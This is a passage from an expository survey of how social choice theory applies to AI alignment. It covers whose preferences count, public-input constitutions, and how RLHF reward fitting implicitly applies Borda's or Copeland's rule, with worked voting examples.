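- 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, and favours the linguine
- 10% in one that counts all animals and favours the curry
- 20% in one that forbids pork and permits either of the other dishes

The favourite theory selects the pie, while the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Copeland's rule also picks the linguine, which beats the curry by 70% to 10%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry because it is the only dish to which no delegate would strongly object. They admit that this is a judgement about how the talks would go, not a formal result. This is a weakness, since two people with identical credences could imagine the same debate and reach different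 verdicts.

The parliament also has Condorcet's problem. When the delegates' majority preferences form a cycle, it can choose x over y one day, y over z the next, and z over x the day after.

Gustafsson raises a related difficulty for methods that avoid comparing stakes across theories. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories and expects news that will raise one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky one worth 5 on the theory that has gained credence and 1 on the other. She will take the risky option if she follows the more probable theory or any credence-weighted vote, because 60% of her credence will favour it. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the news will support it, so always taking the risk is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. The same calculation gives 3.4 on the second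 theory, so always taking the risk is worse on both theories than always playing safe, which is worth 4.

A parliament that met before the news could avoid this mistake, since delegates from both sides would vote for the safe option. Newberry and Ord accept that, in general, the more decisions a session covers, the less often the parliament chooses a plan that every theory ranks below an alternative. A single session covering a whole life would eliminate the problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

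## Whose preferences an AI system should reflect

The designers of an AI system for millions of people have to decide whose views it should follow. Copeland's rule can't help with this, because it needs a list of individuals and their preferences to start from. Someone weighing moral theories doesn't have this problem, because the credences she uses are all her own.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions: *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are), and *aggregation* (how to combine them). He is responding to two proposals that seem to spare designers from choosing values themselves. Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they could think as well as it does. Under "bottom-up" ethics, an AI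 learns values from the people around it, much as a child does. Both combine many people's views into one, but Baum found almost no discussion of social choice in the writing on either.

### Standing

Baum's main example is a self-driving car. It can travel fast, which suits the people inside, or more slowly, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. Suppose it has three settings, and these people have views about them:

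- Five occupants, of whom three rank the settings fast-moderate-slow and two rank them moderate-fast-slow
- Four neighbours, of whom two rank them moderate-slow-fast and two rank them slow-moderate-fast
- Eight people who speak for future generations, all with the ranking slow-moderate-fast

| Who has standing | Fast against moderate | Moderate against slow | Fast against slow | Copeland winner |
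|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 3–2 | 5–0 | 5–0 | Fast |
| Occupants and neighbours | 3–6 | 7–2 | 5–4 | Moderate |
| All three groups | 3–14 | 7–10 | 5–12 | Slow |

Each setting wins once, even though everyone's preferences and the voting rule stay the same. Borda's method and plurality voting pick the same three winners, so switching to either of them would not change what this car does.

The number of representatives matters too. If four people represented future generations instead of eight, moderate would still beat slow by 7 to 6. No number is obviously right. Future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, so representing them in proportion would let them decide everything, but leaving them out would give them no say.

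It is also hard to decide whether children, animals and AI systems should have standing. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections normally exclude children. A robot that manages livestock and learns its values only from farmers could continue to treat the animals badly. If AI systems have standing, somebody could win a vote by making copies of one, because anonymity requires the rule to treat every copy like any other voter. But Baum thinks excluding a group merely because it would outvote everyone else is arguably unjust, and compares this to apartheid in South Africa.

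### Measurement

The views people appear to hold depend on how one measures them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy. The designers could defend either as following her real values. In the example above, three occupants seem to prefer fast. If one of them ranks moderate first when asked, moderate wins even if only the occupants have standing.

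Measured preferences can vary widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a loss of 100 in ten years' time counts as 186 today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of this variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to have come from their methods.

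One response is to use the preferences people would have after careful reflection, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out, and Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this beforehand. One philosopher's case is weak evidence about reflection in general. Still, a designer who uses idealised preferences has to decide how long people should reflect and whether they should do it alone or together. These choices could change the result.

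Animals can't answer questionnaires and future people don't exist yet, so the designer must also choose someone to speak for them.

### Why "follow society's values" is not neutral

Baum concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because their decisions determine how it would do so. An AI could hold a vote on who should have standing, but someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. He points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

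Designers make similar choices about aggregation, even if they never think about it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and a persistent minority soon taught it to be obscene. Its training in effect gave more weight to whoever sent the most messages. Weighting preferences by strength is also difficult, because some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another thinks nobody may ever restrict driving, an AI might record two opposing, infinitely strong preferences.

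This means designers can't avoid ethical choices by deferring to society. It is a weaker objection to giving people a say in decisions that affect them. Baum thinks social choice can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views, and that its difficulties make it more attractive to program a chosen ethical theory directly. But a designer who programs utilitarianism must also decide whether animals and future people count, as Baum acknowledges, and has chosen the theory for everyone else as well. The lack of neutrality is therefore a reason to defend these decisions openly, but not much of a reason to consult fewer people.

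Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advice could set the weights, though someone would still have to choose its members. A survey about how a chatbot should behave comes too late for people who think the chatbot shouldn't exist. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the public could have a say much earlier, beginning with whether to build a system for a given purpose.

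### Preferences, principles and roles

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to make these decisions. The paper focuses mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give responses that people are likely to prefer. When evaluators disagree, this training already combines their preferences, though usually without an explicit rule. The paper proposes asking a jury to rank several responses to the same prompt, combining the rankings with a chosen social welfare function, which could be Copeland's rule, and training the model on the result.

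They don't recommend a particular rule, and their example shows why it is hard to choose one. Of 23 people, 4 rank three options A-B-C, 4 A-C-B, 9 B-C-A, 4 C-A-B and 2 C-B-A. Instant-runoff voting elects A, ranked pairs elects B and Borda's method elects C. Under Copeland's rule all three tie, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Unlike in the car example, people can agree on the electorate here and still disagree about who won, because they favor different rules.

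Some familiar conditions may matter more for AI than for elections, and others less. Conitzer and his co-authors stress independence of clones, because a chatbot's responses are often very similar. They are less sure about anonymity, because developers might reasonably give more weight to experienced evaluators. They also warn about strategic ratings. Suppose two evaluators give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. The median would stay at 6 whatever rating the third evaluator gave.

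Mahendra Prasad's framework for applying social choice to alignment uses *approval voting*, in which people mark every option they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins. If people judge each option on its merits, adding another option doesn't change the existing totals, so approval voting avoids Arrow's problem in much the same way as median grades do. It also has the same weakness, because one person may accept anything tolerable while another accepts only a favourite, and a new option may change what people are willing to accept.

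The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that alignment requires principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, and that it doesn't require finding the true moral theory. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) takes from him the idea that people may accept a result they disagree with if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. This is a good reason to give people equal votes, but it doesn't determine who should be able to vote.

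The economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish *direct* alignment, with the goals of whoever operates a system, from *social* alignment, which also takes account of its effects on other people. A car that speeds because its occupants want it to is directly aligned with them but socially misaligned with their neighbours. Better engineering can help a system do what its operator wants, but it can't settle a conflict between the operator and everyone else, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws and social norms to do that. On their account, a developer doesn't need to hold a vote on the style of someone's private emails. The case for collective decisions is much stronger when a system's behaviour affects people who aren't using it.

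A more radical position is that preferences are the wrong target. Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argued in 2024 that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that acting consistently on a preference doesn't make it acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

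Under the proposal, people have to agree on an AI system's role, which may usefully narrow their disagreements. People who disagree about euthanasia, for example, may agree on how a medical adviser should discuss it. But if they also disagree about the adviser's role, the negotiators still need a way to combine their preferences into a decision, and somebody still has to decide who takes part.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

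Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that social choice theory makes "universal AI alignment using RLHF" impossible. He treats the evaluators as voters and a model's responses as the options. Arrow's theorem then implies that any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must make one evaluator a dictator. He also concludes from Sen's result about private choices that a democratic process can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one person.

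Arrow's requirement of an ordering holds for ordinary RLHF, because the training gives each response a numerical score. Choosing a single response instead of ranking them all would not help much, since similar theorems cover rules that only pick winners. Unrestricted domain is more doubtful, because people may disagree in every possible way about abortion, but probably not about whether a chatbot should invent medical references.

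Independence is again the condition to give up, as Conitzer and his co-authors point out. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align an AI democratically, but the theorem isn't about uniqueness. Without independence, a developer can choose from many rules that treat evaluators equally, including Copeland's. Mishra is right that developers should publish which rule they use.

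He illustrates the disagreement between rules with a profile in which 30% of evaluators rank three responses a-b-c, 45% rank them b-c-a and 25% rank them c-a-b. These rankings produce a majority cycle, though he doesn't mention it. Response a beats b by 55% to 45%, b beats c by 75% to 25%, and c beats a by 70% to 30%.

The argument from Sen is weaker. In Mishra's example, a model can describe a political party as fascist, as not fascist, or as too complicated for either label. The evaluators rank these answers as follows:

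- Evaluator A: complicated, fascist, not fascist
- Evaluator B: not fascist, complicated, fascist

Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences leads to an inconsistency because it requires ranking "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". But B's ranking satisfies both requirements. It also satisfies the Pareto condition, because the evaluators agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist". To produce Sen's cycle, B would have to rank the answers "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated", from best to worst. Both evaluators would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist".

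Changing B's ranking fixes the arithmetic, but it is still hard to see why either evaluator should have a right to decide. Sen's example of a private matter was the colour of one's own walls. A model's description of a party isn't private to any one evaluator if everyone gets the same description. If the model can answer each user differently, users can choose for themselves. Letting them choose conflicts with the Pareto condition only if people care a great deal about what assistants tell other users, as Lewd and Prude cared about each other's reading. Some people do, but a developer has good reason to ignore many of these preferences.

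Mishra's other example is a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist. A personal setting could satisfy this student without affecting anyone else. Mishra's recommendation of "narrow" alignment, with different models for different groups, is reasonable for such cases. But Sen's theorem shows only that, for some patterns of preferences, no rule can meet all of the theorem's conditions. This doesn't establish Mishra's claim that every model will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

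Separate systems are less useful when the disagreement is about effects on other people. If half the public wants AI systems to refuse to help with some dangerous activity, giving the other half a more permissive model doesn't resolve the disagreement. Conitzer and his co-authors compare using separate systems to diners splitting up between two restaurants, but warn that AI systems with different goals, unlike the restaurants, might come into conflict.

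### A voting system for runaway cars

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that chooses whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that showed each visitor 13 dilemmas and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 people. Anyone who visited the site could take part, so the voters were not chosen to represent any particular public.

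The system described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. It then combined people's choices in three steps:

1. For each person, estimate how much weight they give to every feature. Adding up an outcome's weighted features gives its estimated utility for that person.
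2. Average everyone's weights to produce a single set.
3. In a new dilemma, choose the outcome with the highest utility according to the average weights.

Copeland's rule appears in the paper's theorems, but the system never applies it to the 1.3 million people's own preferences. The average weights describe an imaginary population whose members all have the same utilities and differ only through random error. In such a population, a ranking that puts a better outcome above a worse one is at least as common as the same ranking with those two swapped. Noothigattu and his co-authors prove that the outcome with the highest average utility therefore wins or ties for first under any rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity. These rules include Copeland's rule, Borda's method and plurality voting.

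This makes the choice of rule irrelevant, but only because the averaging has already removed the disagreement. Suppose two people rate outcome A one unit above outcome B, and a third rates B five units above A. Under the paper's statistical model, the first two each choose A 84% of the time, while the third almost always chooses B. The average vote for A is 56%, so A should win under Copeland's rule. But A's average utility is one unit below B's, because (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1. The system therefore picks B and predicts that 84% of its imaginary population would agree. Its method is closer to adding up utilities than to counting majorities, and it uses the randomness in each person's answers as the common unit of utility.

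Such reversals seem to have been rare in practice. The researchers found that the system's choice matched the Borda winner in rankings sampled from the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Borda's method and Copeland's rule agree when there are only two outcomes, so averaging overturned the estimated majority in about 2% of those cases.

This test doesn't show whether the individual models were accurate. People had answered only about 14 questions each. In a simulation with 20 voters and five options, models based on 30 answers per person found the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. The researchers also question whether gender and profession should affect who lives, although the website's dilemmas included both.

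The result was a prototype that no car used. Some of the same researchers then applied the approach to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food among hundreds of organisations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The electorate was tiny, but its members understood the decision and were affected by it.

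### A constitution from public votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a method called *Constitutional AI*. Developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and an AI model uses it to judge responses during training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to supply the principles instead. Huang and colleagues report the results.

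The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own statements after voting on 30. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping the model up to date with the news. The remaining 275 statements had received 38,252 votes.

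Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one almost twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score, called *group-aware consensus*, which is the estimated proportion who agree in one group multiplied by the proportion who agree in the other. Suppose the larger group contains two thirds of the participants, and compare these two statements:

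| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 78% | 0.43 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

Statement A has more supporters, but B has the higher score. The organisers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, so even a statement that everyone in one group supported needed the agreement of 72.3% of the other.

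*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is too simple because either group could block a statement that a large majority of all participants supported. But the method protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of participants, spread across the two groups, rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still pass easily.

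Copeland's rule would have been hard to use here because the participants did not rank the statements and the organisers wanted a list of principles, not a winner. Judging each statement separately made the voting simple but gave no guidance on trade-offs between conflicting principles, which Huang and colleagues left to the model.

To test the effect of public input, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. The two models performed almost equally on tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether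 the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Surprisingly, the model trained on public input matched Americans' answers to opinion-poll questions slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want an AI to follow their rules without wanting it to share their opinions, so comparing a model's opinions with the public's can be a poor test of whether it does what the public asked.

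They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The bias scores and sample answers show that changing the constitution changed the model, but they do not show that the model carried out the public's wishes.

### Public input and company decisions

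OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people judged examples instead of writing principles. The participants were in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices.

Arrow's framework requires rankings like these as input, but OpenAI did not use a voting rule to combine them into a group ordering. It asked an AI model to rank the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

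A researcher and an automated system separately looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce these disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The survey led to changes in the document, but the participants had no vote on them, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The average also hides disagreement among the participants. OpenAI left that disagreement for future research, but to a social choice theorist it is where a rule for combining preferences is most needed.

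One sensible reason for not letting the participants decide was that they judged individual responses without considering wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule would make large-scale political manipulation easier. But a company that can reject any proposal is using public opinion as advice, however carefully it collects the rankings.

Anthropic's more recent constitution also gives the company the final say. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the 84-page document appeared in January 2026, and Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly acknowledges it is not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

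In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving the public more power through a representative council of 100 randomly selected Americans. The council would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions. Developers could ignore the choice, but only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts.

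Copeland's rule would be a poor way to choose several constitutions from the pool. Suppose 60 members prefer each of three similar constitutions to everything else in the pool, while the other 40 prefer three quite different ones. Each of the majority's favourites beats each of the minority's by 60 to 40, so the majority's three take the top three places and the minority gets none. A rule designed for proportional representation would probably give the minority one of the three places, which is a better result if the point of approving several constitutions is to accommodate people who disagree.

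## Which voting rules training on human comparisons applies

The voting rule that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies depends on how the developer prepares the data on people's choices. One way of preparing the data produces Borda's ranking, and another produces Copeland's.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned to answer prompts by imitating examples. Three steps follow:

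1. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person, the annotator, picks the better one.
2. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response x a score r(x).
3. The developer trains the language model to write responses with high scores.

The second step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards in place of utilities and β set to 1. An annotator then prefers x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The developer looks for the scores that minimise

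L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one term for each comparison. A winner whose score is 1 point higher than the loser's adds 0.31 to this loss, while a winner whose score is 1 point lower adds 1.31. Choices that contradict the current scores therefore have more influence on them.

In the third step, developers include a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Ideally, training then multiplies each response's original probability by e^(t·r(x)), where t measures how strongly the developer pushes for high scores, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that it is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

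### Disagreement treated as noise

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score for all annotators and treats disagreement between them as random error. This is often sensible. For example, when annotators judge which of two summaries is more accurate, some will misread the text. But if the prompt asks for an opinion on a bad poem, some annotators may consistently prefer honesty and others kindness, and they would still disagree however carefully they judged.

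*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that in such cases fitting a reward model fixes a trade-off between the annotators' values as well as performing estimation. Gölz and his co-authors describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. The voting system for self-driving cars also had an imaginary population, but its designers estimated each person's weights before averaging them, whereas ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices from the start. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

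Voters in an election choose from a short list, whereas a language model can write an almost unlimited number of responses, and annotators see very few of them. The reward model has to extrapolate to new responses, new prompts and the preferences of people who were never asked. To find out which voting rule training applies, theorists ignore these complications. They consider one prompt and a fixed list of responses, assume that the developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair, and let the reward model give each response any score.

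### Why the scores follow Borda's ranking

Let p(x,y) be the share of people who prefer x to y, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. The loss is then

L(r) = −Σ p(x,y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum covers every pair in both directions. A small increase in r(x) changes the loss at the rate Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x,y)], summed over x's rivals. At the minimum this rate is zero, so

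Σ p(x,y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of people, and the right side is the total the reward model predicts for x. So the fitted scores match each response's total, though they may not match the results of individual contests.

It remains to show that a higher total means a higher score. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x also competed against itself, turns the right side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including x. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t. So if x has a higher Borda score than y, then f(r(x)) > f(r(y)), and therefore r(x) > r(y).

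The equation for the totals appears in Zermelo's 1929 paper, and Halpern and his co-authors trace several later rediscoveries. Anand Siththaranjan and two co-authors pointed out the equation's consequence for RLHF in 2023.

If annotators see some responses more often than others, the same argument works, but each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears. The ranking then depends partly on which comparisons the developer chooses.

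### One set of preferences, two winners

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank colours red-green-blue and three rank them blue-red-green. The Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green.

If every person labels every pair and the developer uses all the labels, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares people's actual preferences with what these rewards predict.

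| Preference | Actual share | Share predicted by the rewards | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% | Red |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% | Blue |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% | Blue |

Each colour's total is right. For example, blue's two shares add up to 120% in both columns. But red gets a higher reward than blue, even though three of the five people rank blue first.

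Suppose the developer first replaces the labels for each pair with the majority's choice. Every share in the equation becomes 1 or 0, so the left side is the number of contests a response wins. By the same argument as before, the rewards rank the responses by number of wins, which is Copeland's rule when no contest is tied. Blue has two wins, red one and green none. Xiao, Shi and colleagues derive both rankings from a single lemma in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). Their Copeland result is closely related to Moon's 1968 proof about Zermelo's method.

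With majority labels, Blue never loses, so raising its reward always reduces the training loss and no finite reward is best. The developer can fix this by adding a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, which adds a multiple of r(x) to the right side of the equation. That side still rises with r(x), so the ranking remains Copeland's.

Training can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to name each colour, and the developer uses all the labels. With t = 1, the trained model names red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With t = 10, it names red 95% of the time, even though red's reward is only 0.31 higher than blue's.

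Supporters of Borda and Condorcet have long disagreed about whether a result like red is bad. Nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and his co-authors explain that Borda's method rewards broad acceptability, and that its critics think this favours bland responses over distinctive ones. A defender of majority rule can reply that red leads only because green was on the list.

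### Do developers take majority votes?

Halpern and his co-authors write that in many prominent deployments, developers deliberately reduce labels to a majority vote because they regard the size of the majority as noise. If so, Copeland's rule has found a prominent new use in training models. But the eight works they cite for this appeared between 2020 and 2024. They include a 2020 paper on training models to summarise text and Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI. Those two are poor evidence of how companies train models in late 2026.

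Xiao and his co-authors, by contrast, say that usually at most one annotator labels each pair, both in public data sets and in the development of modern language models. Both accounts may be right, but about different data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that all the leading labs use RLHF, but the company statements it quotes concern early systems such as Google's Bard. A lab that uses RLHF could also be following either rule, so it is unclear how much Copeland's rule shapes current models.

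With one annotator per pair, the majority's choice is that annotator's choice, so the two methods give the same result. Xiao et al. use this to explain why RLHF works well despite violating many of the conditions in social choice theory. If one response wins every comparison in the data, the reward model ranks it first.

This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a response can win every comparison in the data without being the one most people prefer. Suppose a large population has the colour preferences above, in the same proportions, and different random people label each pair. The possible results have these probabilities:

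| Annotators per pair | Blue wins both its contests | Red wins both its contests | The labels form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

With one annotator per pair, red is more likely than blue to win all its comparisons, although blue is the Condorcet winner in the population. Using three annotators per pair helps only a little. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If it scores similar responses alike, it again combines labels from different people, and its ranking is probably closer to Borda's.

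Xiao and his co-authors acknowledge that their version needs far more annotators and data to get reliable majority votes. *Differential Voting* (2026) instead proposes new loss functions, one that approximates Copeland's rule and another that approximates Kemeny's. The approximation is necessary because a Copeland score jumps when the share of voters preferring one option to another crosses 50%, while the usual training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. A closer approximation matches the voting rule better but can make training less stable. The practical advantage is that a developer has to choose a rule openly instead of getting Borda's by default from a standard formula.

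### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several ways, and this can change a Borda ranking. Suppose the colours stand for three answers, and the model also writes a paraphrase of blue. Annotators can't tell the two versions apart, so they split evenly between them. Two people prefer red to blue, so the paraphrase adds 2 to red's Borda score. The even split adds 2.5 to blue's, which reduces red's lead from 1 to 0.5. A second paraphrase produces a tie, and a third puts blue ahead by 13.5 to 13, although nobody has changed their mind about the three answers.

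Majority labels would protect blue here, because every version of blue beats both red and green. They offer less protection when the answers form a cycle, since Copeland's rule is itself sensitive to clones.

Developers can delete exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to identify. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires that when a response almost identical to an existing one is added, the two receive almost the same reward and the rewards of the existing responses barely change. The paper proves that the standard method does not meet these requirements and proposes a weighted loss that does.

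Each response's weight is the probability that it is the nearest response on the list to a random point in the space of possible responses. Near-duplicates share one region and so divide its weight between them. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In the example, if red, green and the blue family each have a weight of one third, red stays ahead however many paraphrases of blue the model writes. In experiments that approximated both methods with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more.

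These weights resemble the option sizes that MacAskill and his co-authors added to the Borda rule, and those sizes were hard to set. A developer can at least measure distances between responses, but the result depends on the numerical representation chosen for the text. In the example, red beats blue only if green's weight is more than one fifth, so the winner depends on the size of the region around green, an answer that nobody ranks first.

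The guarantee also assumes that preferences change gradually as responses change. "The moon landing happened" and "the moon landing never happened" differ by only one word, but most people would strongly prefer the true one. A representation that placed them close together would therefore break this assumption.

### Are cycles inevitable?

No set of rewards can reproduce a majority cycle, because ranking by score always gives an ordering. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with two thirds of the votes. Predicting those shares would require each winner's reward to exceed the loser's by log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 3 log 2, but differences around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward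 and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are the only obstacle to representing the majority's preferences with rewards. (Matching the exact shares is harder, as the colour example shows.) They also prove that cycles become almost certain in their model, which rests on these assumptions:

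- There are at least three annotators, and each has a complete ranking of the responses without ties.
- Every response has a positive weight. Each annotator's ranking comes from picking a first choice at random in proportion to the weights, then a second choice from the rest, and so on.
- The number of responses grows.

If all the weights are equal, this is the impartial culture model from voting theory, and the probability that at least one cycle exists approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

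Dong and her co-authors misreport this as a result about a growing pool of annotators. With three equally weighted responses, the probability of a cycle never gets much above 8.8%, however many annotators there are. If the weights differ, adding annotators makes cycles less likely. A response with twice another's weight ranks above it two thirds of the time, so in a large pool the majority will almost certainly prefer it. When every majority prefers the response with the higher weight, no cycle is possible.

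A single cycle among thousands of responses also does little harm if it involves only poor ones. Liu and co-authors have a more worrying result about the top of the ranking. With three annotators, and weights within fixed bounds, the probability of a Condorcet winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses would make one about a tenth as likely. This assumes that annotators' rankings are as random as in the model, which is doubtful when some responses are plainly wrong.

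A reward model can also hide a cycle by failing to distinguish the responses in it. Dong and her co-authors show that using more features to describe each response reduces the error from treating different responses as the same, but can expose more cycles that no reward can fit. In their tests on synthetic data and three real data sets, including the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

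### Nash learning

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback* in 2023. The developer fits a model that estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, rather than giving each response a reward. The developer then trains two language models to write responses that people would prefer to the other model's. Training aims for an equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing its own behaviour.

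This equilibrium is a maximal lottery when there is a single prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the colour example, the trained model always outputs blue. In the symmetrical three-way cycle, it outputs each answer a third of the time.

Reward-based training handles that cycle badly. In theory all three rewards are equal, but chance variation in the data will leave one slightly ahead, and strong training then makes the model give that answer almost every time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) raises this objection and compares reward-based training to a search for Copeland winners, which are often tied. The comparison is more accurate for training on majority labels than for ordinary RLHF, but both break ties arbitrarily, and the paper likewise proposes choosing at random.

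Random choice is easier to defend here than in a school board election. A language model may answer the same question thousands of times, so a lottery divides the answers among users instead of deciding everything in one irreversible draw.

Liu and his co-authors argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. But by their theorem, without the penalty the model gives more than one answer only if there is no Condorcet winner. If x and y are the only two responses and 51% of people prefer x, the model never gives y. This protection is strange because a minority of the same size can get a share of the answers or nothing, depending on whether it is in a cycle.

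Xiao and his co-authors want the model's answers to reflect how many people prefer each one. If 60% of people prefer x and 40% prefer y, the model should write x 60% of the time. With more than two responses, their proposal gives each one a probability roughly equal to the share of people who rank it first. In the colour example, the model would say blue 60% of the time, red 40% and green never. The proposal therefore gives no weight to a compromise that everyone ranks second. It also seems wrong for questions of fact, where the model would often repeat a popular mistake.

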